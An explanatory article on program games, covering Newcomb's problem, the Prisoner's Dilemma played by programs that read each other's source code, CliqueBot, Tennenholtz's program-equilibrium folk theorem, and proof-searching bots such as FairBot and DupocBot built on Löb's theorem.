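# Newcomb-like games played by programs that receive source code as input

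## Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

A program game is a game in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other program's source code, or some information about it, and outputs a move. The players then receive the underlying game's payoffs for that pair of moves. Economists have written about such games since the 1980s, chiefly because visible source code allows cooperation between players who would otherwise betray each other. Philosophers and decision theorists arrived at nearly the same games from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. The puzzle becomes more concrete when the agent is a program, because running a program is a good way to predict what it will do.

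In these Newcomb-like games, the payoff depends on the outputs of two programs, one that somebody submits and one that a predictor runs. When the two programs are identical, as they may be, it is unclear what the submitted program ought to output and whether its author would want that output.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it, in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque box ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if she predicted two-boxing. The player knows these rules and that the predictor has an excellent record. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares,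 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

Nozick laid out two competing arguments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), which he wrote for Gardner's *Scientific American* column. The argument from prediction is that, given the predictor's record, a one-boxer will almost certainly find the opaque box full and a two-boxer will almost certainly find it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the two-boxer 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

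According to the dominance argument, the player should take both boxes because the million is already there or it isn't, and the player's choice can't change that. If it is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Either way, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

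In Gardner's column, Nozick replied to the many one-boxers who thought the arithmetic settled the matter. He described a man who does not know which of two men fathered him. One carried a dominant gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship, and the other did not. The man would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so by the same arithmetic he should play baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no career choice changes who his father was. A correlation between an act and a state of the world is therefore not enough reason to set dominance aside, and a one-boxer needs to explain how a predictor differs from a gene.

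### The dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. In one version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. Defecting dominates cooperating because it earns one point more whatever the other player does. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, but they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

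Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem in its payoff structure. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, made the stronger claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take his own $1,000, so neither can affect whether he gets the million.

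The Prisoner's Dilemma seems to lack only a predictor, and Lewis relaxes this requirement in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided that whether the player gets the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the player, putting it in a replica of the predicament, and watching what it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other prisoner serves as a replica of the player, though usually a poor one.

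A single formula describes both games. Let *b* be 1 if the player's program one-boxes or cooperates, and 0 if it two-boxes or defects. Define *a* the same way for the other program, whose output decides the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and is the opponent's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Newcomb's problem: payoff = 1,000 + 1,000,000·*a* − 1,000·*b*

Prisoner's Dilemma: payoff = 1 + 2·*a* − *b*

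| Own output *b* | Other program's output *a* | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,001,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $0 | 0 |

The general form is *k* + *B*·*a* − *c*·*b*, with *B* > *c* > 0. A program's own cooperative output lowers its payoff by *c*, and the other program's cooperative output raises it by *B*. The constant *k* does not affect any choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) contains a Prisoner's Dilemma of this type in which cooperating gives the other player an adjustable amount *G* and defecting gives oneself 1. Setting *G* to 2 produces the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The paper's term for games in which each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs is "additively decomposable". Some Prisoner's Dilemmas are not additively decomposable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example,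 defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no single *c* fits.

The formula also shows how accurate a replica has to be for the puzzle to arise. Suppose the player thinks that the two outputs agree with probability *p*, whichever output he chooses. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of *k* + *B*·*p* − *c*, and defecting has *k* + *B*·(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* exceeds (1 + *c*/*B*)/2. When *c* is a thousand and *B* is a million, the threshold is 0.5005, so a replica barely better than a coin toss is enough. Lewis gives this figure, and many of the letter-writers had already worked it out. For the payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0, the threshold is 0.75. Below the threshold, both arguments lead to defecting.

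Lewis would defect at any value of *p*, even if he were certain that his fellow prisoner would decide as he does. He again relies on the dominance argument, because his choice doesn't affect the other prisoner's, so taking the thousand leaves him a thousand better off. People rarely test that conviction, because *p* = 1 is hard to arrange between humans. It is easy to arrange with programs, since anyone can copy a file, and two deterministic copies that receive the same input will output the same move.

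### Programs that read programs

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, defines the program game version of the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows. Player 1 chooses a program p1 and player 2 chooses a program p2. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", possibly with some randomness. Player *i* then receives

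u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)),

where u_i is that player's payoff function in the ordinary game and p1(p2) is the output of p1 when its input is the text of p2. The text of p1 occurs twice in this expression. If player 1 submits something else, the change can alter player 1's own move and also the opponent's move, because p2 reads the new text. An ordinary simultaneous move has no such second effect. The simplest program to exploit it cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else.

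The definition works only if both programs produce an output, and they might not. If p1 starts by running p2 on p1, and p2 starts by running p1 on p2, the calls nest forever and neither program outputs a move. Oesterheld therefore assumes either that the programs are certain to halt or that a failure to halt counts as some default move, such as defection.

No program can correctly predict the output of every other program. If a program Q could, somebody could write a program P that runs Q on P's source code and outputs the opposite of Q's answer, so Q would be wrong about P. *Decision Theories*, an essay series about an imaginary tournament for computer programs, concludes that a well-written prediction routine must sometimes return "Unknown". Many programs are still perfectly predictable, and a predictor can always get an answer by running a program that halts.

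A program that compares its opponent's source code with its own needs access to both. The organiser can supply the program's own code, and Oesterheld's programs generally have direct access to theirs. Otherwise, the program can be written as a quine, which reproduces its own source code without reading it from anywhere. A quine cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain the quotation, and so on for ever. Instead, it stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, and fills the gap with the template to produce the complete program.

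Oesterheld notes that his results hold whether the organiser gives a program its own source code or the program produces the code itself as a quine. The accuracy of supplied code depends on the organiser's honesty, whereas a quine computes the code from its own contents. In both cases, the code doesn't show whether the program is running as the player or inside somebody's simulation of the player.

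### The programmer and the predictor

Newcomb-like games add a predictor to this arrangement, a truthful experimenter usually called Omega in the literature. The *programmer*, who wants the highest expected payoff, picks the *submitted program*, which outputs *b*. Omega draws and runs the *sampled program*, which outputs *a*. The sampled program is the submitted program itself in Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, and the copy in a dilemma against a copy. Omega can also draw the sampled program at random from some collection, and then the two outputs may have little relation to each other.

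The tournament in *Decision Theories* shows the need to distinguish the programmer from the program. The organisers may enter exact copies of a contestant's program, but the contestant keeps only the prizes that the original wins, and the program cannot detect whether it is the original or a copy. A contestant might want the original to defect and the copies to cooperate, but no program can do this, because the original and the copies run the same code on the same inputs.

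### What the code should be

Asking what a program "should" output sounds odd when its code already determines the answer. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, restated the question to remove this oddity. An AI's decision algorithm has source code S, receives an input string X that represents all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai remarks that answering "Run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

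Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X. Every program that calls S on X receives Y, and so does every program that calls a logically equivalent S′ on X, even if the text of S′ looks nothing like that of S. On this view, the world in Newcomb's problem is a program that calls S twice on the same input, once when Omega decides whether to put the million in the box and once when the player chooses which boxes to take.

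Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the options, and the theory treats that dependence as causal rather than merely evidential. In Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the box before the program chooses, so the choice has no causal effect on its contents and the theory recommends taking both boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory recommends defecting against a copy because the program's choice has no causal effect on the copy's choice.

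Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. If the function returns "one box", Omega's model of the player also returns "one box", and the opaque box contains the million. The player should therefore take one box, and a program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself should cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither affects the other.

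That comparison gives an answer to Nozick's story about the gene. A predictor works from a representation of the player's decision and a gene does not, so when the functional theorist supposes a different decision, the prediction changes with it but the gene stays the same. But if S in fact returns "both boxes" on X, then supposing that it returns "one box" means supposing something mathematically false. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would somehow supply beliefs about what follows from such suppositions, and described handling logical uncertainty as an open problem.

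Updateless decision theory grew out of Dai's essay. It recommends following the policy that looks best before any input arrives, where a policy is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing policy yields $1,000,000 and a two-boxing policy yields $1,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Dai's example of a fair coin better shows what is distinctive about the theory. On heads, Omega asks the player for $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000 if he predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on heads. A player who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so the theory recommends paying even after seeing heads.

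Defenders of two-boxing usually reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Omega fills the box according to what players do, however they decide, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This debate has gone on for decades with little change.

Causal decision theory recommends that the programmer submit a one-boxing program, although a running program that applied the same theory at the boxes would take both. The recommendations differ because the programmer acts earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of causal decision theory would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment would still affect the prediction. A programmer who submits code before Omega runs it is in the same position.

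*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which this gap is easy to compute. The player's policy is to one-box with probability *q*, and the opaque box contains 10 with the same probability. The transparent box contains 5. For any fixed policy, two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy's expected reward is 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. The four possible rewards are 15, 10, 5 and 0, so this is the Prisoner's Dilemma above with every payoff multiplied by five.

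Programmers do not always want their programs to cooperate. In the discussion below Dai's essay, a commenter imagines that Omega asks two people to design one AI each, and that the AIs then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If the two designers would themselves defect in such a game, they should want their AIs to defect too, even if that requires writing an exception into an otherwise updateless algorithm. To avoid such exceptions, the commenter suggests that an AI given input X should return whatever its creator would have entered for X in a giant table of optimal outputs. The right entry then depends on what the creator's choice of program can influence, and that choice does not influence the opponent's move when nobody reads the program.

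## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

When the opponent's program does read the submitted code, the programmer's choice of code can influence the opponent's move. The oldest program written for this purpose compares two texts:

```
Input: the opponent's source code X
if X is identical to my own source code:
    output "cooperate"
else:
    output "defect"
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. They also named the simpler programs CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. CliqueBot always halts because it doesn't run the opponent's program or try to predict what it will do.

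### Origins

R. P. McAfee described the program in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee wrote the program as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute, while Howard wrote it in BASIC. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the idea onward through a section of a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which introduced the field's central concept. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to Howard and its formalisation to Tennenholtz,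 without crediting McAfee.

Howard wanted to examine an argument for cooperation that Anatol Rapoport had put forward in 1966. Two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. If one cooperates, so will the other, and therefore both should cooperate. Howard found the argument strange and preferred to stay out of "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". He replaced the players with programs and let each program read the other, an idea he took from the economist Ken Binmore. (Binmore himself thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, as Barasz and colleagues point out.)

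Howard then imagined a tournament with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which every player meets every other player once. Five players run CliqueBot, which he called MIRROR, and five run DefectBot. A DefectBot gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points in each of its four games against the other CliqueBots and 1 point in each of its five games against DefectBots, for a total of 13.

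He also had to show that a program can recognise its own text, which he did with the quine technique. The first 18 lines of his 37-line BASIC listing are instructions, the next 18 store those instructions as data, and the last is END. The program compares its stored lines with the opponent's first 18 lines, then puts the word DATA in front of each and compares them with the next 18. If any line differs, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

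### Why two CliqueBots form an equilibrium

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs, one per player, from which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz notes that this is simply a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. For player 1, the condition is

U₁(p1, p2) ≥ U₁(p1′, p2) for every program p1′,

where U₁ is player 1's expected payoff after the programs have read each other and moved. The condition for player 2 is the same with the roles reversed.

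Let K be the text of CliqueBot, and suppose that both players submit K. Each program finds a match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. Now suppose that player 1 submits some other program P. Player 2's program finds that P differs from K and defects. Player 1's payoff is 1 + 2·*a* − *b*, where *a* is the opponent's output and *b* is P's output. Since *a* is now 0, player 1 gets 1 − *q* on average if P cooperates with probability *q*. This is at most 1, whereas K would have given him 2. The game is symmetric, so player 2 can't gain by deviating either, and (K, K) is a program equilibrium.

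The proof assumes nothing about P except that its text differs from K. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for every Prisoner's Dilemma. A deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is by definition lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The proof therefore also covers the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which don't fit any formula of the form *k* + *B*·*a* − *c*·*b*.

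The three programs defined so far give the row player these payoffs against each other:

| Row player's program | Against CliqueBot | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 0 | 2 |

CliqueBot never gets 0, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. CliqueBot also does at least as well as DefectBot against the three opponents in the table, but it would do worse than DefectBot against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot.

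Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium. Neither program reads its input, so neither player can change the other's move, and each does best by defecting. Visible source code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why testing for equality pays

The equilibrium resembles the dilemma against a copy, where two identical programs must make the same move. Howard thought his model made Rapoport's argument "completely clear". But the programs in this equilibrium don't need to be alike. In another of Howard's examples, program P cooperates only with program Q, and Q cooperates only with P. Two copies of P would defect against each other, as would two copies of Q. Yet P and Q form a program equilibrium by the same proof as before, because if either player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1.

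Cooperation scores higher in both cases because the opponent's program reads the submitted text and defects if that text changes. Suppose a programmer edits one word of CliqueBot so that it defects when it finds a match, hoping to get 3 points against a cooperating CliqueBot. The edited file no longer matches the original, so the opponent's CliqueBot defects too, and he gets 1 point instead of 2. If the opponent's program could not read his code, its move would stay the same and the edit would gain him a point.

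The code a programmer submits causally affects what the other program does, so causal decision theory recommends that he submit CliqueBot if he expects the other player to submit it. He doesn't need a logical counterfactual, because he is comparing two files he could actually submit. This causal argument doesn't apply against a copy that doesn't read the player's code.

In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan remarks that programs like CliqueBot don't calculate expected utility. They follow a hard-coded rule, so the arguments for that rule are reasons for a player to submit such a program, not reasoning the program does when it runs.

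### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the idea from mutual cooperation in one game to a large range of outcomes in any game with finitely many players and actions. His result is a folk theorem, a name first used for results about repeated games that game theorists widely knew before anyone published them. Players in a repeated game can deter deviations by threatening to punish them in later rounds, whereas programs can punish a deviation in the same round because they read each other's source code before they move.

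According to the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least his minimax value. A set of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by each independently choosing an action, or a probability for each action. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold him to, possibly by choosing their actions at random, when he makes his best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 1, since a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting.

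To show that programs can sustain any such outcome, Tennenholtz has all players submit the same text. It contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each player *i*, the actions by which the others hold *i* to his minimax value. When the program runs, it

1. takes the number of the player it is playing for;
2. compares every other player's program with its own text;
3. plays its part in punishing player *i* if the program of player *i* differs;
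4. plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the texts match.

If only one player submits a different program, he gets at most his minimax value, which is no more than he would have gotten under the agreement. The agreed programs contain no loops, so they always halt. Their source code is identical, but they can make different moves because each has a different player number.

The other half of the theorem is that no equilibrium gives a player less than his minimax value. In a two-player game, this is because he could switch to a program that ignores its input and plays the mixture of actions that guarantees him that value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot is such a program, since it always gets at least 1.

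The theorem also permits unequal outcomes. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability *x* and player 2 with probability *y*. Their expected payoffs are 1 + 2*y* − *x* and 1 + 2*x* − *y*. Both are at least 1 as long as neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Programs can therefore sustain an outcome in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time, which gives player 1 an average of 2.5 and player 2 an average of 1. They can't sustain an outcome in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 always defects, because player 2 would get 0.

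The word "independently" in the definition of feasible payoffs matters in some games. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places, and they get 2 and 1 at the first, 1 and 2 at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. If they toss a shared coin to choose the place, they always meet and average 1.5 each. If each randomises separately, they sometimes miss each other, so 1.5 each is not feasible in Tennenholtz's sense. Cooper and colleagues make the restriction explicit by calling payoffs feasible "without correlation" when players can reach them by randomising independently.

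With so many equilibria, the programmers have to settle on one. If player 1 submits the text for the agreement that favours player 1, and player 2 submits the text for the corresponding agreement that favours player 2, each program finds a mismatch and punishes the other, so both players get 1.

### Small differences in the text

Programmers who want the same outcome can still write programs that fail to cooperate with each other. Howard observed that anyone can make a new self-recognising program by adding a few spaces to a line of his listing and changing the stored copy to match. The new program cooperates with its own copies but not with the original. Renaming a variable has the same effect. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different,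 defect, else cooperate". These two programs defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues note that two CliqueBots also defect against each other if they use different schemes for encoding programs as numbers.

In Howard's ten-player tournament, ten CliqueBots with the same text would get 18 points each. If five of them had one extra space in their source code, each player would get 2 points in four games and 1 point in five, for a total of 13. A CliqueBot would get the same total if those five players were DefectBots. Barasz and colleagues warned that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

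If two CliqueBots fail to match, both defect and each player gets 1 point, the same as with two DefectBots. Programmers who agree to submit the same text don't need to trust each other, because if one breaks the agreement, the other's CliqueBot defects. The one who broke it then gets at most 1 point, and the other gets at least 1. The hard part is reaching the agreement. Oesterheld says that two people who can talk beforehand may simply settle on a text, but that this is much harder when they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and the programs do more than play one Prisoner's Dilemma.

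Several changes allow cooperation with a somewhat wider range of programs. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that the programs use to play the dilemma. These must still match exactly, but the rest of the code may differ. He suggested this partly to answer the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual. LaVictoire and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, restricted to programs that would cooperate in return. This works, but the programmers of two cooperating programs must have anticipated each other's code.

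Comparing the programs' behaviour instead of their text would not fully solve the problem, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike on every input. Filan also points out in the interview that Oesterheld's two wordings describe programs with different behaviour. Given the text of the first program as input, the first program cooperates and the second defects, so even a perfect test for identical behaviour would distinguish them. Later designs avoid the problem by using proof or simulation to try to establish only whether the opponent will cooperate in the game at hand.

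### Text matching in tournaments

Filan took part in a tournament for programs that read each other's code, organised through the prediction-market site Manifold. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran for too long. In the AXRP interview, Filan says many programs searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", then cooperated if they found it and defected if they didn't. He doubts that this strategy makes sense on close inspection, but he thinks simple text analysis was better than nothing for entrants who couldn't fit a cleverer program into the limits.

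Two programs that search for the string and also contain it will cooperate, and each gets 2. They don't form an equilibrium, because a player can do better by submitting a program that contains the string and always defects. The opponent finds the string and cooperates, so the defector gets 3 and the opponent gets 0. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He believes the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

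Howard had already discussed this weakness in a biological setting. Biologists had considered a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards anyone else with the label. A mutant that has the beard without the altruism can exploit the others. A string in a program's code is a similar label, since a program can contain it and still do anything. CliqueBot's label is its entire program, so an impostor who copies the label submits a program that cooperates with CliqueBot.

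## Programs that predict the opponent instead of comparing code

A program can also ignore how its opponent's code is written and respond only to the move that the code produces. The simplest way is to run the opponent's program and copy the result:

```
Input: the opponent's source code X
run X with my own source code as its input
output whatever X outputs
```

This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Extra spaces or renamed variables in the opponent's code make no difference. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld notes that it would work well if the players submitted their programs in turn. A second player who knew that the first had submitted it would do best to submit a program that cooperates with it. But if both players submit it, the two copies run each other forever.

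A usable program has to break the loop so that it halts, and it also has to arrive at cooperation. Two programs that each do what the other does could both cooperate or both defect, and their instructions don't determine which. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed looking for such self-consistent outcomes directly, but Barasz and colleagues object that many pairs of programs have several of them and others have none. A program can both halt and arrive at cooperation by searching for a proof about the opponent, or by simulating the opponent most of the time and occasionally cooperating without running the simulation.

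### Searching for a proof

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. Peano arithmetic can prove facts about programs because numbers can encode a program's text and arithmetic can describe its execution. Barasz and colleagues credit FairBot to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

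Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, since no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore study a bounded form called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It has a fixed length limit *k*:

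```
Input: the opponent's source code X
for every text of at most k characters:
    if the text is a valid proof that X cooperates with me:
        output "cooperate"
output "defect"
```

DupocBot always halts because it has a finite number of texts to check, and checking whether a text is a valid proof is mechanical. Its counterpart, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), looks for a proof that the opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

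The limit *k* can change the outcome of even the easiest match. With *k* = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters, but with *k* at a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

DupocBot is unexploitable at every *k*. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the axioms prove only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. By the same reasoning, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

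### How two copies come to cooperate

When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Although each search depends on the outcome of the other, both programs find a proof and cooperate, provided that *k* is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove the conditional "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. It can't prove the conditional for every S, since it would then prove everything. When S is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

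The argument is easiest to follow for FairBot, which has no length limit. Call the two copies program 1 and program 2. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.

1. Program 1 cooperates if B has a proof, so if B has a proof, A is true. Likewise, if A has a proof, B is true. Peano arithmetic can prove both conditionals, because they merely describe the code.
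2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Program 1 therefore has its proof of B, program 2 has its proof of A, and both cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, so no loop arises. The steps depend on what each program searches for, not on how it is written, so two FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share a strong enough core.

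Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. His version assumed that a system can verify a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues removed this assumption for a specific proof system. They proved that the second proof's length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, which is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate at every sufficiently large *k*.

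Two such DupocBots also form a program equilibrium. Suppose one player submits a different program. If the opponent's DupocBot still cooperates, it has found a proof that the new program cooperates, so the player who switched gets 2, as before. If DupocBot defects, that player gets at most 1.

The five steps don't involve payoffs, so they still work if "defect" replaces "cooperate" throughout. They then show that two CupodBots find proofs of each other's defection and both defect, even though they cooperate by default. By contrast, the program that defects by default cooperates with its copy. In the AXRP interview, Filan compares the search to a self-fulfilling prophecy and says the programmer should choose the good one by searching for a proof of cooperation.

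A variant called CIMCIC searches for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. When the opponent is a copy, both halves of the statement describe the same output, so the proof is easy and doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because if it cooperates, the statement it proved implies that its opponent does too.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

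Critch and colleagues listed the match between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the only one to cooperate. The remaining possibilities were that both cooperate, both defect, or CupodBot alone cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that CupodBot alone cooperates whenever both programs have the same limit *k*. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

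The proof relies on a symmetry: swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. In the proof system used, making the same swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The swap turns this into a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot searches for, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. So both fail, and each program makes its default move.

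The result depends on the proof system being symmetric between the two moves. Duclaux and colleagues represent the moves by symbols of equal length and add an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Critch and colleagues had asked about any proof system that meets some general efficiency requirements, and some of these systems may lack this symmetry.

Even specialists can mispredict these matches. Critch and colleagues described another program, DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. Since a proof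 of its defection would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and so DIMCID defects.

To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Because Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them, but readers still have to trust the ten definitions the theorems rest on and an existing Lean library for mathematical logic. Running the programs could not have produced the outcomes, because searching every proof up to a useful length takes far too long.

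### When a program must prove that a search fails

The Lean proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search fails.

CupodTrollBot, for example, cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It tests for CupodBot by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, that search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this, so it needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that a search through all proofs of at most *k* symbols finds nothing. Checking the candidates one by one would take far more than *k* symbols, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3.

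Such proofs can't always be short. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false. It therefore defects, but no proof of this is short enough for the program to find.

The difficulty also affects attempts to exploit CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious defect and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that

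- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails, which requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in a stronger system that adds this assumption to Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

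That solution is for programs without length limits. For a bounded PrudentBot, Duclaux and colleagues could show only that the outcome depends on the open question about short proofs. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot if such proofs exist, and otherwise defects against both.

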